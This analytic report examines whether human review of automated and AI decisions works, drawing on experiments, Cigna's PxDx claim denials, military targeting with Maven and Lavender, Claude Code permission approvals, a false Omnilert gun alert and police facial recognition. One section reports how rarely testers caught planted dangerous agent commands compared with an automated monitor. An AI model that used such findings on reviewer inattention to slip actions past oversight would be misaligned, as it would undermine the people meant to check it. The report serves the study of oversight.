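The doctors in Qazi's study had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so lack of time is not the only reason people accept bad advice. Two other experiments varied how much time people had.

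In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 members of the public 78 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then gave a final one. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

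The system's help raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have scored 92.3% by accepting every answer it gave. The system was wrong on 7.7% of pairs, and participants' final answers were wrong on 21.1%. By the formula, they must have rejected at least 14.5% of its correct answers, and more if they caught any of its errors. They also accepted some of its wrong answers, especially when they were unsure of their own. On the pairs that the system got wrong, participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to the wrong answer 33% of the time, against 6.7% for those who had said they were definite.

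Participants changed their answers more often when they had less time, and they also seemed to accept more of the system's errors. Accuracy on the pairs the system got wrong fell by 44% in the two-second condition and by 31% in the ten-second one, but each condition had only two such pairs, so Hua and colleagues could not rule out chance. Overall, the extra eight seconds raised final accuracy by 2.2 points.

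Professionals also rely more on a machine when they are under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with a working AI. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. In their final estimates, the staff gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means copying it.

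The researchers then counted how often a wrong AI figure moved someone from the right side to the wrong side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or 7%, and equally often with and without the countdown. But the resulting estimates missed the true figure by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. The AI also moved people from the wrong side to the right side 29 times, so it did slightly more harm than good on this measure, even though it brought estimates closer to the truth on average.

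Participants felt more confident with the AI than without it, and those who felt more confident in their AI-aided answers had relied on the AI more. A reviewer's statement that they were happy with a decision is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

Neither experiment yields a minimum review time. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. Someone on the 300th case of the day may have a full minute for it but no longer be paying attention.

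### Reviewers who know that a system is biased

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested the expectation that better information helps reviewers resist a faulty system. Their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design. The researchers first had 528 other people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used facts such as education and income along with gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Each professional,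 acting as an employer or a lender, chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from one of the models or no advice. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

The researchers warned the professionals who used a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how an applicant's gender and nationality had affected the grade. They still followed it as readily as their colleagues followed the fair model. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model, which favoured men, turned it into a bias against women and also produced a bias against Italians.

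However, the reviewers often rejected the AI's recommendations. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Reviewers can therefore override an AI often and still discriminate, because the advice they reject may not be the biased part.

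The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support that, though the professionals rejected so much of the generic model's advice that their choices were probably less skewed than the model's own would have been. They also rejected good advice, and most would have earned more by following either model throughout.

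In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer who expects staff to correct a biased system may have to tell them so explicitly. A University of Washington hiring experiment suggests that people also fail to correct racial bias. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants' choices among equally qualified candidates reflected the bias in simulated AI suggestions.

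### Power and the sense of responsibility

An organisation may limit what reviewers can do to prevent mistakes. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how such limits affect a reviewer's sense of responsibility. They asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency offered six possible actions, but a simulated AI blocked any it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one, depending on their group. The researchers made the drone crash in the last emergency whatever participants chose.

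People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with more, and felt they had understood less and done less to cause it. People with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Everyone could reject all the actions, but participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, and having that option did not make the one-action group feel responsible. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejecting every action was a "pseudo-choice", since doing nothing could not save the drone. A clerk who can approve the refusal of a claim or leave it in the queue, but can't pay the claim, is in much the same position.

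The experiment measured how responsible the overseers felt, which may differ from how much an employer, a victim or a court would blame them. That difference matters for anyone placed in a moral crumple zone. If a company announces that a named supervisor is accountable but gives them too little choice to feel accountable, the supervisor may take less care.

Restricting choice measurably improved safety only in the one-action group, whose members contributed almost nothing to the decision. In the first nine emergencies, they made more successful decisions than the other groups because the AI always left the correct action available. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ from each other.

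### When review improves results

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compares the three using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

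Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this can happen. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI was more accurate without them. People asked to identify birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. In the formula's terms, the people identifying birds had a high catch rate and a low wrongful override rate.

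The right comparison depends on what an organisation has changed. A hospital that gives its doctors an AI tool should compare the result with doctors alone, and on average it can expect an improvement. A company that adds reviewers to an automated system should compare the result with the system alone. If it automated the task because the system was more accurate than its staff, the average result suggests that having those staff check each decision will make the decisions less accurate. The company might still keep reviewers to catch rare but disastrous errors.

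Two popular aids, explanations of the AI's reasoning and displays of its confidence, made no significant difference on average in these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When people had both explanations and this feedback, the human–AI combination tended to beat the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30, though the true figure could be zero), but it did worse when they had explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31).

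This is a promising lead, but none of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between them could be responsible. Feedback is also hard to provide in some jobs. A loan officer who wrongly refuses an applicant never finds out that the applicant would have repaid. The lender could provide some feedback by planting errors and telling its reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed.

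Chen's team recommends that makers of mammography tools concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms themselves. But a more sensitive tool usually marks more places, and readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none. A clinic that adopted a more sensitive tool without giving its readers more time could lose some of the benefit.

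Another approach is to keep the person's judgment independent of the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models. Combining the two produced better results than either alone, because people and models make different mistakes. Nobody reviews the AI in this arrangement. A hospital that adopted it could no longer say that a human makes the final decision, although its patients might receive better diagnoses.

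### How far laboratory results apply at work

Most experiments contain far more errors than a working system would. In Qazi's trial, one group of doctors got flawed advice on half of their cases, and Chen's tool was wrong on 28 of 60 mammograms. Researchers need many errors to measure how well people catch them, and the six in the face-matching experiment were too few. Rarer errors may be harder to catch because reviewers stop expecting them. But someone who uses one system for years may learn where it tends to fail, which a volunteer can't do in 20 minutes.

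Accountability could also lead reviewers at work to catch more errors, or fewer, than the people in these experiments did. Nobody in the experiments could lose a patient, a job or a lawsuit. A radiologist who faces those risks may look harder at a scan that the software has passed, or may follow the software because a mistake is easier to defend if the computer also made it. Professionals at work can phone a colleague or order another test, which should raise their catch rate, but they also have interruptions and targets, and usually no researcher is watching them.

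The experiments are therefore enough to reject the assumption that a qualified person who sees the output will reliably correct it, but they can't show how many errors a particular hospital's radiologists catch. The hospital could measure that by planting errors in the software's output. About 100 planted errors would be enough to measure a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. If the software were wrong in 2% of cases, the hospital would need about 5,000 ordinary scans to collect 100 genuine errors, and someone would have to establish the right answer for every scan.

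## Time and approval records from working systems

An organisation's own figures can sometimes show that the review it describes could not have happened. If *R* reviewers work *H* hours each and handle *N* cases between them, the average case gets at most *R* × *H* / *N* hours of attention. A maximum of a few seconds rules out most kinds of review, but a maximum of an hour proves much less, because reviewers may not have spent that time on the cases.

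### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known figures of this kind come from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna has used a tool called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts as reasons for it. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, Cigna sends the claim to one of its medical directors, who are doctors it employs, to sign the denial.

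In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through the PxDx process over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of physician time, or two and a half weeks' work for one person. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken about 25,000 hours, or some 78 doctors working full time for the two months.

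A typical claim may have received even less attention than the 1.2-second average suggests. If the doctors had spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred, that alone would produce the average, with no time left for the other 99. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that "we literally click and submit" and that 50 denials took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but ProPublica also reported a separate count from a company spreadsheet, which listed 121,000 denials by one medical director in January and February 2022. If that doctor had spent eight hours on denials on each of the roughly 40 working days in those months, each claim would have got about 9.5 seconds. Former Cigna doctors said that the spreadsheet's figures were total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them. If the count is right, this doctor had time to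 compare two codes for each claim but not to read many patients' files.

Cigna says on its website that PxDx is simple sorting technology, without AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says that PxDx handles claims after patients have been treated and automatically pays 94% of them, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. It adds that a physician can resubmit a denied claim with a new code or appeal. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which lawyers Danas and Tishyevich filed for the two sides of a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna said the medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offered no other.

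The 94% describes the software's decisions, not the doctors'. Doctors saw only the mismatches, and Cigna has not said how many of those they decided to pay. If they paid almost none, they may have been rubber-stamping denials, or the coverage policy may have left them nothing to decide.

That second possibility is Cigna's best argument. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test under its policy, and a doctor who knows the policy may need only a glance to see that a claim has none of them. But a glance at the codes can only confirm that the software matched them correctly. Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain, had a $350 test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D, and Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months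 after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test had been necessary.

A longer review would also have removed much of the reason for using PxDx. Former executives told ProPublica a denial normally cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for low-cost tests than to deny them. In 2014 it estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Those denials would have lost money at the normal processing cost. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said manually reviewing every rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more medical directors.

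### The ruling in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and five other members of Cigna-run health plans have sued the company in California. They say their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept this promise because, even by the plaintiffs' account, doctors were the ones using PxDx.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in March 2025, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. Courts often defer to an administrator's reading of its own plan. Drozd assumed that the most deferential standard applied and still found that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of a California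 law that lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that at 1.2 seconds per request, doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Drozd therefore assumed, rather than found, that Cigna's doctors took 1.2 seconds. He found that if they did, their signatures did not turn the software's output into a doctor's decision.

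He also dismissed much of the case. Every plaintiff lost the claim for unpaid benefits because none had identified plan terms that covered their treatment. Three of them, including Kisting-Leung, also lost their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer swore that the company sends a particular letter after each PxDx denial and that these three claims had no such letter. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence. Patients can't see which process handled their claims, so the company's records were decisive on this point.

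Three plaintiffs can still argue that Cigna breached its duties as a plan administrator, and two of them can also sue under California's unfair competition law. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the PxDx "claim review process" to determine whether some services were medically necessary. Since that phrase can include the doctor's sign-off, the admission does not settle who decided, though the records might. The parties agreed to coordinate evidence-gathering with a similar case in Connecticut, and proposed a timetable under which they would still be filing arguments on 24 December 2026 about whether the case can proceed as a class action.

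### 2,000 targets in 96 hours

The Pentagon has published a figure for how fast its targeting system works, but not for how long people spend reviewing targets. In June 2026 its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave a sworn statement to a federal court in Mississippi. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that a military version of Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's xAI, had helped US forces send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in Iran within 96 hours. According to Spill, he credited the workflows of Maven, the targeting system that includes Grok. E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* reports that the government was opposing a civil rights group's lawsuit, which the government said threatened the power supply of an xAI data centre. Stanley was therefore not answering a question about human oversight, and the government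 had a strong reason to stress the system's speed.

Over the 96 hours, US forces struck one target every 2.88 minutes on average. Each review could have taken longer than that, because many people can work at once. The number of reviewers needed at any moment is the length of a review divided by the interval between targets. A 30-minute review would require 30 / 2.88, or about 11 people, at any moment, and 33 people to cover three eight-hour shifts a day.

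The pace was probably uneven. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that about 1,000 targets were hit in the war's first 24 hours. At that rate, one every 86 seconds, 21 reviewers would have to work at once to keep up. Two independent reviews per target would require 42 reviewers, which is still a small staff for a war of this size. There could also be fewer reviews than targets if one review covered several buildings in the same compound.

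Judging the quality of review from the rate therefore also requires staffing figures and the date of each target's review. Analysts may have chosen many of the targets months or years earlier, with hours to spend on each. But an early review can go out of date, as seems to have happened with the school in Minab, and a later one may be rushed. Admiral Cooper's statement that humans make the final decisions is consistent with either case, and with a staff of three or 33 reviewers.

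In April, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of some 13,000 targets had emerged in real time and that US forces had "immediately addressed" them, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*. Nobody could have reviewed those 4,000 targets before the war. Klare gives 38 days for the 13,000 strikes, so the 4,000 averaged about one every 14 minutes, and three reviewers working at once could have given each target half an hour. The shortage would be of time between a target's appearance and the strike, which adding reviewers can't extend. A log of when each target appeared, when a reviewer opened the file and when the weapon was released would show how long the reviewer had.

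### Lavender and the 20-second check

The Israeli military's Lavender system is one of the few cases where people who approved targets have described how long they took. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer, who described his role as a "stamp of approval", recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target early in the war and approving dozens a day.

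At that speed, someone could check all 37,000 names in 206 hours. The officers said they mainly checked whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Twenty seconds may be enough for that. Abraham also reported that the military had checked a sample of Lavender's output and found about 10% of it wrong. Checking the person's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but it would miss a male civilian with a militant's name or telephone, even if the reviewer spent ten minutes on it.

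The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. These directives may exist even if officers ignored them in the first weeks of the war. In its reply, the military did not say how long the examinations took or how many targets analysts rejected. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders can't check their account either.

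### Permission requests from coding agents

Companies that make coding agents can measure approvals much more easily, because many of these agents ask permission before running each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The comparison with plans shows that users will sometimes refuse the agent. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, such as its cost or design, whereas most single commands are harmless and routine. A careful user would approve nearly all of those commands too.

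The 97% also excludes commands that no user saw. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 43% of active users of the command-line version have set rules that in practice allow almost any command. An employer would need to know its engineers' settings to support a claim that they approve whatever the agent does.

Anthropic then tested whether people catch dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous requests that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50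 or more requests. This fits the decline that Eric Brandwine of Amazon described from experience, although testers who had got through 50 requests by that point may have been clicking faster from the start.

"Auto mode", an automated check that blocks commands it considers risky, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve every command would raise the catch rate to 89.6%. Human reviewers might do better if the automated check left them only a few requests to consider, but the study did not test this.

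Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would be harder to catch. The comparison is also one-sided, because it gives no wrongful override rate for the testers or the automated check.

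### What an override rate can show

No one could have inferred the 13.6% catch rate from the 97% approval rate alone. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A careful user refuses 95 dangerous requests and 205 harmless ones. A careless user refuses 300 at random, including about three dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of the requests, but the careful user approves five dangerous ones and the careless user approves about 97.

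An override rate limits how many errors reviewers could have caught, since they can't have corrected more outputs than they changed. Calculating the minimum share they missed also requires a separate estimate of the system's error rate. If an audit shows that a system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers change 1% of its outputs, they missed at least nine-tenths of the errors.

Changes in the override rate, and differences between reviewers, are more informative than its level. If a supplier releases a faulty update and the rate stays the same, the reviewers have probably not noticed. If an office assigns cases at random and one reviewer overrides 4% while another overrides 0.1%, they are not applying the same standard, though the figures don't show who is right. Setting a target for the rate is risky, because reviewers who must override 3% of cases can do so without reading any of them.

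Seeded errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, measure what share of planted errors reviewers catch. They can't measure how often the system makes its own mistakes, because the tester chooses how many to plant. An audit of past approvals can estimate that rate. Cigna, for example, could draw 1,000 PxDx denials at random and ask doctors to read the full medical records. If 50 proved wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points, and a similar rate across 300,000 denials would mean about 15,000 mistakes. The auditors should not see the first decision, because they may defer to it. Some should come from outside the company, since two of Cigna's own doctors missed the error in van Terheyden's case.

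Appeals are a poor substitute for an audit. ProPublica found that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If so few people appeal, a low number of successful appeals shows little about how many denials were wrong.

### The records that would settle the question

An outsider would need four records to tell whether a claimed review took place and was effective: the time per case, the caseload, the override rate and the number of errors caught. None of the four systems has all four records publicly available.

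| System | Time per case | Caseload | Override rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PxDx | 1.2 seconds on average (Cigna disputes this) | More than 300,000 denials in two months; 121,000 by one doctor | Unknown | Unknown |
| US strikes on Iran | Unknown | 2,000 targets in 96 hours; number of reviewers unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lavender | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | "Dozens" a day for that officer | Unknown | Unknown |
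| Claude Code permission requests | Unknown | Dozens or hundreds a day for each user | 3% | 13.6% of planted commands, in a test with paid testers |

The time per case should run from when the reviewer opens the file to when they decide, and the organisation should report the shortest reviews as well as the average. A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, so the log should also show which documents they opened. Caseload records should include the number of cases and hours worked for each reviewer, so that the reported times can be checked. The override rate should count only cases that reached a person. To show how well reviewers catch errors, the organisation needs results from both planted errors and audits, along with the number of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly changed.

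Much of this would take little extra work, because organisations already collect some of it to manage their staff. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared. It could have added a column for the claims a doctor had read and decided to pay.

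## What investigators found when they checked the review

Outsiders rarely see the records that would show whether a review worked, but inspectors sometimes do, and journalists sometimes find people who know what happened. Their findings about a school in Maryland, the police in England and Wales, and a Chinese ship in the Middle East show that a review can fail even when the reviewers do their job. At the school, reviewers correctly dismissed an AI system's gun alert within about two minutes, but police still drew their guns on a teenager who had been holding a bag of Doritos.

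### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's school system introduced Omnilert, an AI weapons detector, in 2023. The software searches images from the schools' security cameras and sends an alert when something looks like a gun. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen while he was sitting with teammates at Kenwood High School.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that Omnilert sent the alert at 7:04 p.m. and that three people reviewed and cancelled it between 7:05 and 7:06: the school system's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager, and a safe-schools facilitator with the county police.

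At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, Kenwood's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

The principal had not noticed the cancellation. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that the principal received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. Its account draws on a report by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, whose investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone this way could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal reported noticing that message only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and speaking to the county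 police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

The reviewers do not seem to have rubber-stamped the alerts. Omnilert has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If reviewers cancelled the rest, their override rate was above 99%. On 20 October they made the right decision quickly, but it had no effect on the principal, the resource officer or the precinct.

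The alert also became more alarming as people passed it on. Omnilert had flagged an image that might show a gun, and by 7:06 three people had decided that it needed no action. The precinct still sent officers, who drove to the school looking for a person with a weapon. Some of the police department's staff could have corrected this, since one of the three reviewers worked with the department and ten of the 15 people who received the notification belonged to it.

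### The word "trained"

The school system's statement is more detailed than most oversight statements. It says that "trained" safety professionals review each alert and either validate or cancel it. If they validate it, their department notifies the police. "If cancelled, no further law enforcement or safety action is taken." The statement also gives the job titles of the people who reviewed this alert and when they did so, to the minute.

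A few lines later, the same statement records that police arrived 17 minutes after a cancellation. The sentence about cancelled alerts is therefore a rule for what staff should do, and it is false as a description of that evening. The timeline makes a narrower claim, that no further action followed "in the Omnilert system". This is accurate, but the danger to Allen came from phone calls made outside that system.

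The inspector general reported the following month. Investigators had heard that administrators, principals and assistant principals received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because nobody gave them attendance logs. They also found that the school system had held only a few meetings about the alerts and provided no individual training.

These findings do not contradict the statement, because they concern administrators and the statement used "trained" to describe the safety professionals. But the safety professionals were the people who got the decision right. The statement included no similar claim about principals, who also received the alerts and could call the police. The school system described principals' alerts as being "for awareness purposes", which may explain why it gave less attention to how principals would respond.

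Training might not have been enough. Administrators are supposed to contact the central safety staff directly if they have a concern, and the principal reported trying to. If the principal tried before 7:17 and nobody answered, then the principal already knew whom to call, and the safety office needed someone to answer the phone.

The school system responded that the inspector general's report "affirms the information we provided". The Banner's account of the report supports the timeline, but not the claim about earlier training. The school system also said that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November. Investigators had just been unable to verify a similar claim, but a sign-in sheet would be enough to support this one.

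The Banner reported in the week after the incident that school officials and an Omnilert spokesperson had both said the technology worked as intended. That is a reasonable claim about a detector designed to raise many false alarms and rely on people to dismiss them. But the system's safety then depends on the review and on what everyone does with the result.

The company's spokesperson said that lighting and other problems with the image caused the false alarm by making the bag look like a gun. The inspector general concluded instead that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and had not flagged the bag.

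Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at a moving object and does not consider a person's race or gender. But software can make more mistakes about one group than another without receiving any information about race. For example, it might handle some combinations of skin tone and lighting badly. Comparing false alarms across groups of students would test for this, and the thousands of past alerts could supply the data. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Testing the software could not answer that question, because it is about the principal's decision.

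In 2026, students sued over the incident. If the case reaches discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents, message logs could show when the cancellation reached the principal's phone and when the principal tried to call the safety office.

### Who a cancellation has to reach

The reviewers at Kenwood were in the loop for notifying the police, but only on the loop for alerting other staff. Under the school system's rule, the safety department notified the police only after a reviewer had validated an alert. Other staff received the alert without waiting for the review, so the reviewers could only send them a correction, which some might not read.

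The school system could close this gap by holding each alert until someone has reviewed it. If fewer than 1% of alerts need the police, principals would receive a small fraction of the messages they get now and could take each one seriously. But holding alerts would also delay warnings about real guns. At Kenwood the delay would have been about two minutes, which is a long time if someone is about to shoot. As a compromise, the school system could release an alert automatically if nobody has reviewed it within, say, 60 seconds. But at Kenwood, where the review finished at 7:05 or 7:06, the principal might still have received the alert before the cancellation.

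Changing the message would add no delay. If a cancellation replaced the image on the principal's screen with the word "cancelled", nobody could study the picture and miss the decision. The inspector general similarly recommended that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The office also recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts and hold training twice a year for executive staff and the county police.

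The precinct could also have a dispatcher ask the school safety department whether anyone had cancelled an Omnilert alert before sending officers. Officers could still go if the department did not answer or if the caller had seen a gun in person. Forbidding principals from calling the police would be unwise, since reviewers will sometimes be wrong. But the officers should at least know that the only evidence of a gun is a camera image that three people have dismissed.

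### Police who treat a match as evidence

The opposite problem arises when people who receive a machine's output are supposed to check it further and don't. In England and Wales, the official procedure for identifying someone from CCTV footage or a phone clip includes two human checks. A trained operator compares the faces the software returns with the image from the investigation. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and considers the other evidence.

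Officials relied on these checks when they responded to research showing racial bias in the software. Police were said to be confident that their training, processes and working practices protected the public from the bias. The government nevertheless asked HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, to investigate.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, which suggests where to look, and not evidence, which helps to establish what happened. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, quotes the inspectors in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026) as finding that some officers placed "excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks".

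This removes much of the value of the second check, though the file will still show that two people reviewed the match. The investigator is the one who can look beyond the resemblance, but may see no need to if they believe the match is already evidence. This may have happened before Thames Valley Police had Alvi Choudhury arrested.

CaraComp also reports that UK police made 291,341 retrospective searches, which compare faces in existing images, in the year to 31 March 2026. About 216,000 of them (74%) returned at least one possible match. This percentage doesn't measure accuracy, because the software can return a face that resembles the suspect's even if the suspect isn't in the database.

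Police appear to have enough staff to check. If an investigator spent an extra ten minutes looking for other evidence after each of those 216,000 searches, the work would take about 36,000 hours a year, equivalent to roughly 20 full-time staff for the whole country. Some cases would take much longer, but an operator would rule out many matches before they reached an investigator. More time will not help officers who skip the check because they think a match is proof, unless someone also corrects that mistake.

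The inspectors' findings show that over-reliance happens, but "some" could mean a handful of officers or a large minority. A force could find out by taking a random sample of cases in which a match led to an arrest and counting how many files contained independent evidence from before the arrest. A low count would show either that officers were not checking or that they were not recording their checks.

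A second regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found related weaknesses. It audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The regulator called for clear senior oversight, accountability and training for staff who use facial recognition, and for staff to understand their roles. It also asked for clear records of what personal information forces use, where it comes from and who receives it. It said forces met the expected standards in some areas but compliance "remains inconsistent overall".

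According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, compliance was better for live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, than for retrospective searches. The published material does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that live cameras attract protesters and journalists, while retrospective searches are done at a desk and the person whose photograph comes up may never find out.

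Inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Deleting them would protect the people pictured better than improving human review would, because the software cannot match anyone to a photograph that is no longer in the database, and reviewers catch only some false matches.

Sometimes the check doesn't take place. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports that New York's police made about 26,000 facial recognition searches and that about 8,700 of them went ahead without a supervisor's check. If those figures are right, a statement that supervisors check the department's searches would be false for about a third of them. The figures don't show whether the other searches received a careful review or only a signature. Missing checks are easier to count than careless ones, so it makes sense to look for them first and then examine how carefully the other checks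 were done.

On 4 November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog for police use of current and future technologies. The watchdog could do more than inspect training materials if it could require each force to report how many matches its operators rejected, how many its investigators later ruled out, and how many innocent people its officers arrested in the meantime. Forces would first have to record these numbers.

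### A false report about a Chinese ship

The American military came close to a far more dangerous mistake in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the military. According to that report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

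The report was wrong. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), AFP's account of a CNN story, explains that an analyst had used an AI chatbot, which misidentified the ship's cargo. Officials discovered the error and called off the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war".

US Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment, so the story relies on anonymous sources, who may have had their own reasons to describe the incident dramatically. CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying. Trying to board a Chinese ship would have been extremely risky, but it might have ended without a shot being fired.

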